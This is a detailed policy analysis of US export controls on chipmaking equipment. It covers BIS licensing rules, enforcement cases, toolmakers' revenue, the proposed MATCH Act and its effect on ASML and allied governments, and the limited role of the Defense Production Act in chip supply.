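In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its next revision by reporting that Chinese companies of concern had continued to buy tools made outside the United States. Those tools often relied on American technology or contained chips that other companies had made with it. China was also funding its own toolmakers and building more fabs.

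The revision, in force since 2 December 2024, added two foreign direct product rules. One applies to the most advanced listed tools when they go to any country under a US arms embargo. The other applies to companies that BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because they make or could make advanced chips. The second rule covers a wider range of equipment, including ordinary tools.

Both rules can apply to a foreign machine because of a single chip inside it. BIS studied supply chains and concluded that chip plants use American tools, or foreign tools based on American technology, so commonly that a toolmaker should presume any chip was made with them. Since modern chipmaking machines need chips to run, a foreign toolmaker has to presume that its machine is covered.

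The exemptions narrow the rules considerably. A toolmaker in one of the allied countries that BIS lists generally doesn't need an American licence unless its parent company is from China or another embargoed country. For advanced tools, the same exemption applies in any other country with equivalent controls. BIS justified exempting the listed countries because their governments have the authority to control important tools themselves. It did not require each government to have used that authority, so the difference in treatment that American toolmakers complain about is still possible.

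The revision also requires a licence for a key that unlocks a program or machine whenever the program or machine itself would need one, so a supplier can't avoid the controls by sending the software early and the key later. BIS clarified that companies need a licence to provide chip-design software if they know a customer will use it to design advanced chips that will be made in China.

For DRAM, BIS dropped the 18 nm measure because manufacturers could pack more memory into the same area without shrinking the features, either by arranging the cells more tightly or by stacking them. DRAM now counts as advanced if each memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The second test covers high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of.

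### One etching tool, several answers

The United States controlled some plasma etchers until 2015, when it stopped because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply them. The 2023 revision brought back controls for more precise models. One entry covers an etcher that cuts in a chosen direction and has a pulsed power supply, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately heated or cooled elements.

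An otherwise identical machine with nineteen elements falls outside that entry. The table compares the two machines under the October 2023 rules, assuming that both are American and that the buyer is not on the Entity List.

| Buyer in China | Etcher with nineteen elements | Etcher with twenty elements |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned fab known to make only older chips | No licence needed | Licence, decided case by case |
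| A Chinese-owned fab whose chips the supplier can't identify | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| A Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| An advanced fab owned by a company from a close ally | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, presumption of approval |

The twentieth element thus matters mainly at fabs that make older chips, because a supplier to an advanced fab needs a licence for either machine.

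BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so two fabs on the same site can face different licence requirements. If a company makes 28 nm chips in one building and 7 nm chips in another, a supplier can ship the simpler etcher to the first without a licence but needs one for the second. In December 2024 BIS added a warning that it treats buildings as one facility if they are physically connected in a way that lets chip production run across both, unless the supplier can show that the building it is selling to makes no advanced chips. BIS tells suppliers who are unsure to ask for an official opinion.

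This arrangement depends on knowing what happens inside the fabs. One commenter doubted that the US government could do much once a tool had arrived, since a fab might resell a whole production line. BIS replied that a transfer within China also needs authorisation, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site to help run the equipment. If the older fab switches to advanced chips, the supplier will need a licence for each spare part. The supplier must also investigate before servicing an etcher that someone else has upgraded.

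If the 28 nm fab belongs to a company on the Entity List, the supplier may need a licence even for the simpler etcher. In 2024, BIS created an exception for listed fabs that make only older chips, which could allow the supplier to ship the etcher without a licence. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab isn't using the etcher for advanced chips. Only one company qualified when the exception was introduced.

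An equipment maker in an exempt country could sell an ordinary etcher to an advanced Chinese fab that its American rival can't supply, provided its own government doesn't restrict sales according to the chips a fab makes.

### Foreign-owned fabs

The US government had let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment into their fabs in China without individual licences, under a "validated end user" scheme that the Biden administration expanded in 2023. The Trump administration ended this exemption in August 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the companies had 120 days to obtain licences. The bureau intended to license what they needed to run their existing fabs, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

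An allied owner can therefore replace a worn-out etcher but probably can't add one for a new line. This is much stricter than the 2023 presumption of approval. The official reason also changed. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, emphasised loopholes that "put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage", since no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. The new policy treats the owners equally, but makes an existing investment in China less valuable to companies whose governments the United States wants as partners. It might also encourage them to build their next fabs elsewhere.

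### Subsidiaries of listed companies

In September 2025 BIS tried to stop companies on the Entity List from obtaining goods through affiliates. Until then, restrictions on a listed company had not automatically covered its subsidiaries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by a Washington law firm, explains that the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed parties, directly or through other companies. For example, if two listed companies each own 25 percent of a fab, the rule applies to it.

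The rule would not have covered Honor, because Huawei sold the business outright. BIS relies on warning signs it published in 2024 to address such cases. Under that guidance, a supplier should investigate if a new customer has the same senior managers as a listed company or orders a product designed for a listed company.

Within two months the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the rule is not in force and will take effect in January unless BIS acts again.

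BIS gave no reason for choosing two months. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the ministry as linking this to the latest round of trade talks. The matching terms suggest that both governments wanted more time for the same negotiation. Meanwhile, suppliers have to trace the owners of Chinese customers through several layers of companies to prepare for a rule that may never apply.

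The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recently changed more of its rules on chips than on equipment. In January 2026 it eased its review of some AI chip exports. In November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres without announcing any change to the equipment controls. It added no companies to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, although the wider of the 2024 foreign direct product rules applies only to companies that BIS has named.

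### Enforcement in 2026

The largest enforcement case over chipmaking equipment arose from a mistake about the equipment's origin. BIS put a customer of Applied Materials, a California toolmaker, on the Entity List. To keep the business, the company moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made equipment to South Korea and shipped it from there without licences.

Its compliance staff had asked whether the work in Korea amounted to a "substantial transformation". Customs authorities often use that test to decide where an import comes from, but it does not appear in the export regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier. The staff concluded that the machines were foreign-made and checked only their American content. BIS held that the machines were still American products, so the content threshold was irrelevant.

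In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty BIS has imposed. This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, so the shipments were worth about $126 million. A penalty of that size far exceeds the profit from the shipments, but it deters a company only if BIS is likely to discover the violation.

In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under the foreign direct product rule of 2020. Two Bosch subsidiaries had made sensors and car software in Germany, using equipment based on American technology, and supplied them to Huawei or its affiliates. BIS found that Bosch's small team for US export controls lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the new rule. Bosch had reported itself, and the Justice Department declined to bring charges.

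Both companies had compliance staff, and the difficulty in both cases was deciding when a product made abroad came under US law. The 2024 revision has made this harder to decide, because the answer can now depend on a single chip. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in the 2026 financial year. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

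### What the rules cost American toolmakers

The 2022 rule affected some suppliers immediately. One company sold customers in China parts and technology for crystal pullers, the machines that grow the silicon for wafers. It told BIS that its survival depended on a licence. It had told its engineers to stop work, and all its exports were on hold. BIS authorised some business of this kind by letter, and later expressed regret that companies had stopped activities that the rule didn't forbid.

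The restriction on Chinese toolmaking also affected Western toolmakers, because they buy parts from factories in China that needed American items to make them. BIS gave the toolmakers a temporary general licence for less sensitive items, initially until the end of 2025, so that they could find other suppliers. One commenter warned that the restriction would raise the cost of making equipment. American fabs would pay part of the increase if toolmakers passed it on.

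The clearest recent sales figures come from Lam Research, a Californian maker of etching and deposition tools, which reported revenue of $5.32 billion for the quarter ending in September 2025 (Lam Research, 2025). EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) gives China's share of that quarter's revenue and the results for the same quarter a year later. The remaining figures are derived from these.

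| Quarter ending | Total revenue | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5.32 billion | about $2.29 billion (43 percent) | about $3.03 billion |
| September 2026 | $8.22 billion | $2.89 billion (35 percent) | about $5.33 billion |

China's share of Lam's revenue fell, but Lam's sales there rose by about 25 percent, while its sales elsewhere rose by about 75 percent. When toolmakers complain, people often reply that demand from other countries has replaced whatever they lost in China. These figures support that reply, but a single quarter can mislead. China's share had been only 26 percent in the quarter before, when Lam earned 27 percent of its revenue in Taiwan and 20 percent in South Korea (Lam Research, 2026).

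Lam nevertheless told investors in October 2026 that licensing requirements had reduced its revenue and might reduce it further. Both claims can be true, because Lam could have grown strongly and still sold less than it would have without the controls. If it had the capacity to fill the blocked Chinese orders as well as the others, it lost that revenue permanently. If its factories were already full, a blocked order mostly meant that another customer got its machine sooner, and those customers may include the fabs that the United States wants built.

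Lam Research's forecast for the Affiliates Rule comes closer to measuring the effect of a single control. In October 2025, the company expected the rule to cost it about $200 million in the following quarter and $600 million in 2026. The quarterly figure is nearly 4 percent of Lam's revenue at the time, or 9 percent of its revenue from China. Lam had little reason to exaggerate, since it was telling investors what to expect. But BIS suspended the rule within weeks, so nobody can check the forecast against actual results.

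Revenue is also a poor measure of customers lost for good, because such losses build up slowly and would be hard to see during a boom. Companies warned BIS in their comments that foreign firms would "design out" American parts to avoid falling under US law, and Lam told investors that the licensing rules expose it to more foreign competition. Lam's record revenue makes it unlikely that the controls have so far left it short of money for research, but they could do more damage in a downturn, when orders from Taiwan and South Korea fall and Chinese fabs have already switched to other suppliers.

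## The MATCH Act and the dispute over older lithography machines

When BIS extended American law to foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted most toolmakers in allied countries. ASML could therefore keep selling Chinese chipmakers some of the immersion DUV machines that SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips, as long as the Dutch government allowed it. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allied governments a deadline to stop such sales. If they missed it, BIS would have to stop the sales under American law.

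The Act would also leave the executive less room to bargain. BIS wrote the existing equipment rules and can suspend them, as it did with the Affiliates Rule during trade talks with China. The Act is a threat to allies, and it would require BIS to carry out that threat by a fixed date.

### The bill's path through Congress

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. "The United States cannot afford to leave open back doors," he said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced their own version on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced Baumgartner's bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic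 co-sponsors.

Supporters of the MATCH Act then tried to attach it to the NDAA, the yearly defence law. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) notes that Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. A bill included in it therefore has a much better chance of passing than one on its own. Baumgartner drafted a softer version for this purpose in June. In July lawmakers moved to add it to the defence bill along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

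The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Democrats voted against the bill because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The narrow margin is therefore a poor measure of support for the MATCH Act.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the three chip bills. A delay still seemed possible on the morning of 8 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Later that day Representative Mike Rogers released the negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense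 bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text contained the MATCH Act.

As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not voted on the negotiated bill, though a House vote was possible that week. The bill would still need the President's signature after passing both chambers.

Negotiators have weakened the Act since April. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of "several critical advanced tools" that China can buy today. The provisions described below come from the two April bills and the June amendment, and any of them may have changed in the final negotiations.

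### The tools and fabs it covers

Existing American rules depend largely on what a fab makes, so they work only if the supplier and BIS know what it makes. The MATCH Act would add countrywide controls, which keep a tool out of every Chinese-owned fab regardless of its products.

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) selects these tools mainly based on what China can make itself. A tool or component qualifies if no "country of concern" produces it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State can add others under a US arms embargo.

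The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) treats a Chinese tool as "comparable" only if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would like it at least as well as the market leader's, weighing cost, speed, reliability and precision. If SMIC used a Chinese etcher every day but TSMC would still choose an American one, the American etcher would remain under control. Under this demanding standard, controls could last long after Chinese tools had become good enough for Chinese fabs.

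The House bill also makes the comparison as of the day the Act becomes law. Read literally, this wording would keep a tool on the list even if China learned to make it two years after enactment. The June amendment removed the enactment date.

The House bill covers some tools without any test of Chinese capability:

- All immersion DUV machines count, "regardless of overlay". Current American rules sort these machines by how accurately they place one pattern on another, and this provision would make the distinction irrelevant.
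- Tools that etch or fill through-silicon vias count. These are vertical connections that run through a chip, and makers of high-bandwidth memory use them to join the stacked dies.
- Cryogenic etchers, which cut at very low temperatures, and cobalt deposition tools also count.

Public debate about the Act has focused on ASML, but the provision on vias might affect China's AI chips sooner, because Huawei is already short of high-bandwidth memory.

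Tools that already need an American licence for China would also come under countrywide control. If an American firm applied to sell a listed etcher to a Chinese fab that makes only older chips, BIS would have to refuse instead of deciding case by case.

The bill would go further for certain fabs, barring almost any product that contains American parts or a chip made with American technology. These fabs are Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and any plant that belongs, or has ever belonged, to SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker, even if the plant makes nothing advanced. The definition also extends to companies that have a joint venture or joint research agreement with any of these. Taken literally, that could include a European chipmaker's own fab if the company had a joint venture with Hua Hong.

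Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is much narrower. It drops the references to past ownership and to business partners, and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. In both House versions and the Senate bill, the countrywide controls exempt fabs that foreign companies already own in China, but not new foreign-owned fabs.

### Machines already in China

A sales ban would leave China with the machines it has already bought, so the Act also restricts servicing. The House bill defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice. Officials would have to refuse a licence for any of these services at the listed fabs. The bill also defines countrywide controls to include servicing, so ASML might be unable to repair an immersion machine in a Chinese fab that makes chips only for household appliances.

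The June amendment requires a licence for servicing but does not require officials to refuse one. It also requires an annual certificate that the United States and its allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean that the presumption of denial for exports also applies to servicing, or only that the United States and its allies must use the same standard as each other. ASML's remaining business with its existing Chinese customers could depend on which reading BIS chose.

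### What happens after 150 days

Under both April bills, officials would have 60 days to list the tools and fabs, and would immediately start negotiating with allies. The allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt controls with the same practical effect. The table shows how the versions differ.

| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
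| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports to listed fabs | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Denial | Denial | Licence requirement |
| What triggers US controls on an ally's tools | Officials don't certify that all allies have complied | Officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed | Officials don't certify that all allies have complied |

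The trigger for American controls matters more than the number of days. In the House versions, the controls follow automatically for each country that has not complied. In the Senate bill, officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay "would materially undermine" national security. An administration wanting to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands might be reluctant to make that finding, although the bill requires officials to certify either success or failure. It also calls for "positive incentives" to persuade allies, but leaves officials to choose them.

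If an ally did not comply, BIS could claim jurisdiction over the ally's machines because they contain American parts or chips. Under the Act, any amount of controlled American content is enough, which removes the obstacle American officials faced when they tried to block ASML's EUV sale.

BIS could also restrict components instead of the machine itself. ASML develops light sources in San Diego, and the June amendment mentions deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint. BIS could allow American light sources to be exported to ASML only on condition that the finished machines stay out of China. This would have much the same practical effect as restricting the machines directly, but the Dutch would find it harder to call it American control of Dutch goods, since the condition would attach to a part while it was still in the United States.

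Past experience suggests that 150 days is too short. After the understanding of early 2023, Japan took roughly half a year to introduce its controls, and the Netherlands did not control some of the older immersion machines until September 2024. The 240 days in the June amendment would also have been too short for the Netherlands.

A longer deadline, however, gives Chinese chipmakers more time to stockpile machines. They bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024. At that rate they could buy another 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days, or 74 in the 300 days that the June amendment would allow with its extension. SMIC needs only an estimated 40 to 50 machines to print all the advanced wafers it could make in 2026. Before officials can extend the deadline, the bills require them to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but no version bans sales in the meantime.

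Every version also requires BIS to extend its controls on American equipment by the same deadline, whatever the allies do. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs officials to adopt controls that allies don't match in practice. This seems meant to reassure American companies, which have complained for years that foreign competitors can sell equipment they can't. The two provisions seem to conflict if an ally doesn't adopt matching controls and BIS fails to enforce American law against that ally's toolmakers.

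### Whether the Act would slow China's chipmakers

FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorses the Act in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. Closing that gap is worth the cost only if it makes a real difference to what China can produce.

Supporters point out that immersion machines can make chips not far behind the frontier, as SMIC has done at 7 nm. But memory seems to limit Huawei's output of AI chips more than lithography does, and China already has enough immersion machines for SMIC's present capacity. A ban only on new sales would therefore do little to reduce China's output of AI chips in the next year or two. It would matter more towards the end of the decade, if memory becomes easier to get and SMIC or Huawei wants to build many more production lines.

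The servicing ban could have an earlier effect because it applies to machines already in use. How much earlier depends on how fast the machines deteriorate without ASML's help, and there is little public evidence on that. Suppose China has 200 immersion machines, a round number for illustration. If it lost 10 percent of them each year, it would still have 118 after five years, when the House versions of the Act would expire. It would have to lose about 25 percent a year to be left with 47, roughly the number SMIC needs for its 2026 capacity. Chinese fabs could also take parts from some machines to keep others running, and could give the best ones to the advanced lines. The shortage would then mostly affect older chips, which are not the target.

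Counting machines probably understates the damage, though, because a machine that still runs may no longer be accurate enough for multi-patterning at 7 nm. If poor calibration raised the illustrative loss from each of SMIC's 12 to 36 added passes from 1 percent to 2 percent, the total loss would be between 22 and 52 percent, about twice as high, even if no machine broke down. This is the best argument for the servicing ban, and it depends on how well Chinese engineers, some of whom used to work for ASML, can calibrate the machines themselves.

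A servicing ban would also make export controls harder to enforce. BIS has pointed to toolmakers' staff in Chinese fabs as a safeguard against misuse. If those employees had to leave, BIS would know less about what the fabs were making.

Supporters' other main assumption is that China can't replace ASML's machines soon. That assumption is less secure than it was when Baumgartner introduced the bill, because Reuters reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun to build immersion machines. But to replace ASML's machines at the rate China bought them in 2024, the company would have to build about 90 a year, all accurate enough for multi-patterning and reliable enough to run day and night. No published evidence shows that it can build that many or meet those standards.

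### Whether the Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML's main argument against the Act is that forced isolation would help Chinese toolmakers. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported that the company had repeatedly called the bill a bad idea for this reason (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026).

A ban could plausibly speed up China's development of its own lithography machines. A new lithography machine improves only when a fab runs it in production and tells the builder what goes wrong. While SMIC can buy from ASML, it has little reason to give up production time to a worse domestic machine. A ban would give the Chinese builder a captive customer and the Chinese government a stronger reason to fund the machines' development.

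The Chinese government was already pushing its fabs towards domestic tools. In December 2025 Reuters reported that it was requiring chipmakers to use at least half domestic equipment when they added capacity. The rule was unpublished and made allowances for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese tool existed. If the report is right, foreign toolmakers will lose much of the market for new Chinese fabs whatever Congress does. The MATCH Act would mainly affect equipment that China still has to import, most importantly immersion lithography machines.

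China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, before the American controls began, but the reported requirement came after three years of tightening. It could be a continuation of the old policy, a reaction to the controls, or both. A rise in the domestic share of China's equipment purchases since 2022 would be ambiguous in the same way. The controls would raise that share by removing some foreign tools from the market, even if Chinese tools had not improved.

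Foreign toolmakers' sales in China give some indication of how far Chinese fabs have switched to domestic tools. Lam Research sold about 25 percent more there in the quarter ending in September 2026 than a year earlier. Chinese fabs were evidently still eager to buy foreign etching and deposition tools, where Chinese suppliers are strongest. Some of this may have been stockpiling ahead of further controls, but a fab has no reason to stockpile a tool it can replace at home. Substitution has therefore not gone very far, even in the easier kinds of equipment.

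The House versions of the Act would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components, because they treat the toolmakers' plants in the same way as advanced fabs. The toolmakers would face less foreign competition, so whether they progressed faster overall would depend on whether gaining customers helped them more than losing components hurt them. For lithography, which needs very precise optics and light sources, the loss of components may matter more.

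Even if ASML is right that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, the Act could still achieve its purpose. Suppose China would take ten years to match ASML's immersion machines if it could keep buying them, but only seven under a ban. The ban would deny China good new machines for seven years, and ASML would face a serious competitor three years sooner. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive might accept that trade-off. ASML has good reason not to, because it has to think about its markets in the 2030s. This commercial interest helps explain why ASML gives the later years so much weight, but it doesn't make the company's prediction wrong.

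### What ASML could lose

China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and, according to 快科技, about 20 percent in 2026. Estimates of the sales ASML could lose under the Act are in line with the lower share. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that €5 billion to €7 billion of Chinese sales are at risk. That is 15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure of up to $9 billion, about a quarter of 2025 sales.

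These are the sales that the Act would threaten, but ASML might replace some of them. Morningstar added that demand was strong enough for ASML to "redirect most of that demand somewhere else". This is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for about 70 percent of immersion sales in 2024, so other customers would have had to more than triple their purchases to replace them. China's share has probably fallen since then, along with its share of ASML's total revenue. ASML could also shift some staff and factory space to EUV machines, which China already can't buy.

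Servicing income from China is harder to replace, because ASML can't move machines already installed there to customers elsewhere. Boero (2026) reported in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* that ASML also feared knock-on effects throughout the chip industry. The servicing ban is the most likely cause, because manufacturers around the world use older chips from Chinese fabs, and the House bill would also cut off maintenance for immersion machines in those fabs. A shortage of these chips would also hurt American manufacturers, whom the policy of securing supply is meant to protect.

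ASML's at-risk sales to China in one year are worth about as much as it spent on EUV research over 17 years, although only part of that revenue is profit. ASML can probably bear the loss at present without cutting its research. As with Lam, the danger to research would be greater if demand elsewhere fell after ASML had lost its Chinese customers.

### Objections from allied governments

The Dutch government objects above all to the United States deciding by law what a Dutch company may sell. Its ministers had travelled to Washington twice about the bill by late June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and the economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It also told POLITICO that the bill's reach was unacceptable between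 partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reported his warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The House bill of April would nearly end ASML's sales to Chinese-owned customers, but the company could still supply existing foreign-owned fabs in China. McGuire's account of the December text mentions "several" tools, which suggests a narrower ban.

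The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress, arguing that the Act could undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 9 December Sjoerdsma left for Washington again to lobby against the bill.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", because rules and agreements already existed. The Netherlands does have the legal power to stop these exports, since it has required licences for the older immersion machines since 2024. The disagreement is over whether to judge each application on its merits, as Dutch policy has been, or to refuse them all, as the April bills demand of allies.

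The Act lets allies apply the restrictions under their own laws, and BIS may lift its controls on a country that does so. Supporters can fairly say that this respects allied jurisdiction more than an immediate American ban would, but the ally would have little say in the outcome, and American officials would keep checking its decisions. Under the June amendment, BIS would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days if officials concluded that an ally had weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". A Dutch minister who approved too many individual licences could therefore bring American controls back without changing any Dutch law.

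ABC News reported that other European governments support the Dutch because of the implications of the United States imposing its export policy on other countries. Some Dutch politicians have called for protective measures at the European level. Jetten described the issue as a matter of Europe's right to decide its own economic future.

Japan has a similar interest in the outcome. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, names Japan's Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's primary targets. Japan has required licences for immersion lithography exports since July 2023, but that alone would not satisfy the Act. Like the Netherlands, it would have to refuse the applications, or at least presume denial, for as long as it wanted to avoid American controls.

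China's government also denounced the three chip measures in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In 2025, BIS traded away its controls on chip-design software. If the MATCH Act becomes law and China retaliates, BIS will not be free to do the same with the Act's main requirements, though a presumption of denial would still let it approve some licences.

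## The Defense Production Act and chip supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the US government pay for new production and decide which customers a company must supply first, while export controls let it bar companies from supplying certain customers. As of early December 2026, no President is known to have used the DPA to order companies to make chips. The government has used it to prioritize military orders, study the chip industry and fund a few small projects.

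### What remains of a Korean War law

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after North Korea invaded the South. Nadia Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Hudson Institute) describes how the Truman administration used the Act to increase the production of steel, aluminium and military equipment. American aluminium production doubled between 1950 and 1954, to 1.5 million tons a year, but not all of this increase was due to the Act, because the war would have raised output anyway.

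The original Act had seven titles, or parts. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition private property and cap prices. A President therefore can't use the DPA to seize a warehouse of memory chips or limit what their maker charges. Titles I, III and VII remain in use. Title I covers priority orders, Title III covers financing for production, and Title VII contains definitions and powers to survey companies and form agreements with them.

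These powers are for "national defense", a term that Congress has widened several times beyond military production and that now also covers energy, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A processor for a missile clearly qualifies, but a memory chip for a family car does so only if officials can connect it to one of the broader categories.

### How a rated order passes down a supply chain

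Title I lets the government put a rating on a contract, which the supplier must then accept and, where necessary, fill before other work. BIS writes the main rules for these rated orders, and the Defense Department is their largest user. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, manages more than 300,000 rated orders, according to its fact sheet *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*.

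Of the two grades of rating, DX takes precedence over DO, and both take precedence over unrated work. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a DX rating to armoured vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs, so that their makers would have priority for steel.

If the Pentagon orders a radar under a DO rating, the radar maker must put the same rating on its order for processors. The chip designer passes the rating on to the fab, and the fab passes it on to its suppliers of wafers and gases. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, none of them can refuse a rated order on the grounds that they have already promised their capacity to an unrated customer. A supplier that can't meet the delivery date must offer the earliest date it can manage. If an unrated customer sues because a rated order delayed its own, the Act protects the supplier from damages.

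A supplier may normally refuse a rated order for something it doesn't sell, so a memory maker that has never produced processors doesn't have to start. The biggest departure from this seems to have been in 2020, when President Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist company, so the order did not force it into a new business against its will.

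Schadlow reports that, in practice, agencies outside the Defense Department have often not understood how to pass ratings down a supply chain, and that companies struggle to decide which product should come first.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings that the President must make before the government can use Title I to control how the civilian market as a whole distributes a material. One is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The other is that meeting defence needs would otherwise disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Pentagon therefore doesn't need new findings for every radar it buys, but the President would need them to divide the country's memory chips between data centres and carmakers.

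The finding on hardship would have been difficult to make for memory chips in 2026. Civilian buyers were short of them because of demand from commercial data centres, not the armed forces. Officials would have had to argue that the data centres themselves served national defence.

### A rated order for AI chips

To see how a rated order could help the government's supply of AI chips, suppose an American chip designer receives 100,000 AI accelerators a quarter from its suppliers and has promised all of them to cloud companies. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 10,000, to be delivered as soon as possible.

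The designer receives about 1,100 chips a day, so the Pentagon's order takes up nine days of supply and delays every cloud company by about that long. If the Pentagon ordered 50,000 chips, the delay would be about six and a half weeks. In both cases the suppliers still make 100,000 chips a quarter, and the rating changes only who gets them first. Ratings also become less useful as more customers hold them, since a DO order can't take priority over another DO order.

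If the Pentagon wanted a chip of its own design, the fab would have to start with blank wafers. A priority rating would get those wafers onto the production line sooner, but processing them would still take about three months.

The rating might also not bind the fab. An American designer such as Nvidia would have to comply, but most of Nvidia's chips come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, and much of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. American priority rules don't bind suppliers in either place. The Pentagon has agreements with some allied governments, including South Korea's, that encourage their companies to give American defence orders priority, but these are voluntary.

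Export law reaches much further abroad than the DPA. The United States can forbid TSMC to make chips for Huawei, but the DPA does not let it order TSMC to serve the Pentagon first. Officials could try to make export licences for equipment depend on priority for American orders, but that would be a bargain with TSMC, not a rated order under the DPA.

Rated orders are more useful when chips are made in the United States, because a fab in Arizona must comply with them whoever owns it. But those chips also need memory, and Micron, the only large American memory maker, makes less than 2 percent of its chips in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. It is doubtful that an order to Micron's head office in Idaho would bind its fabs in Asia, and the governments there might object.

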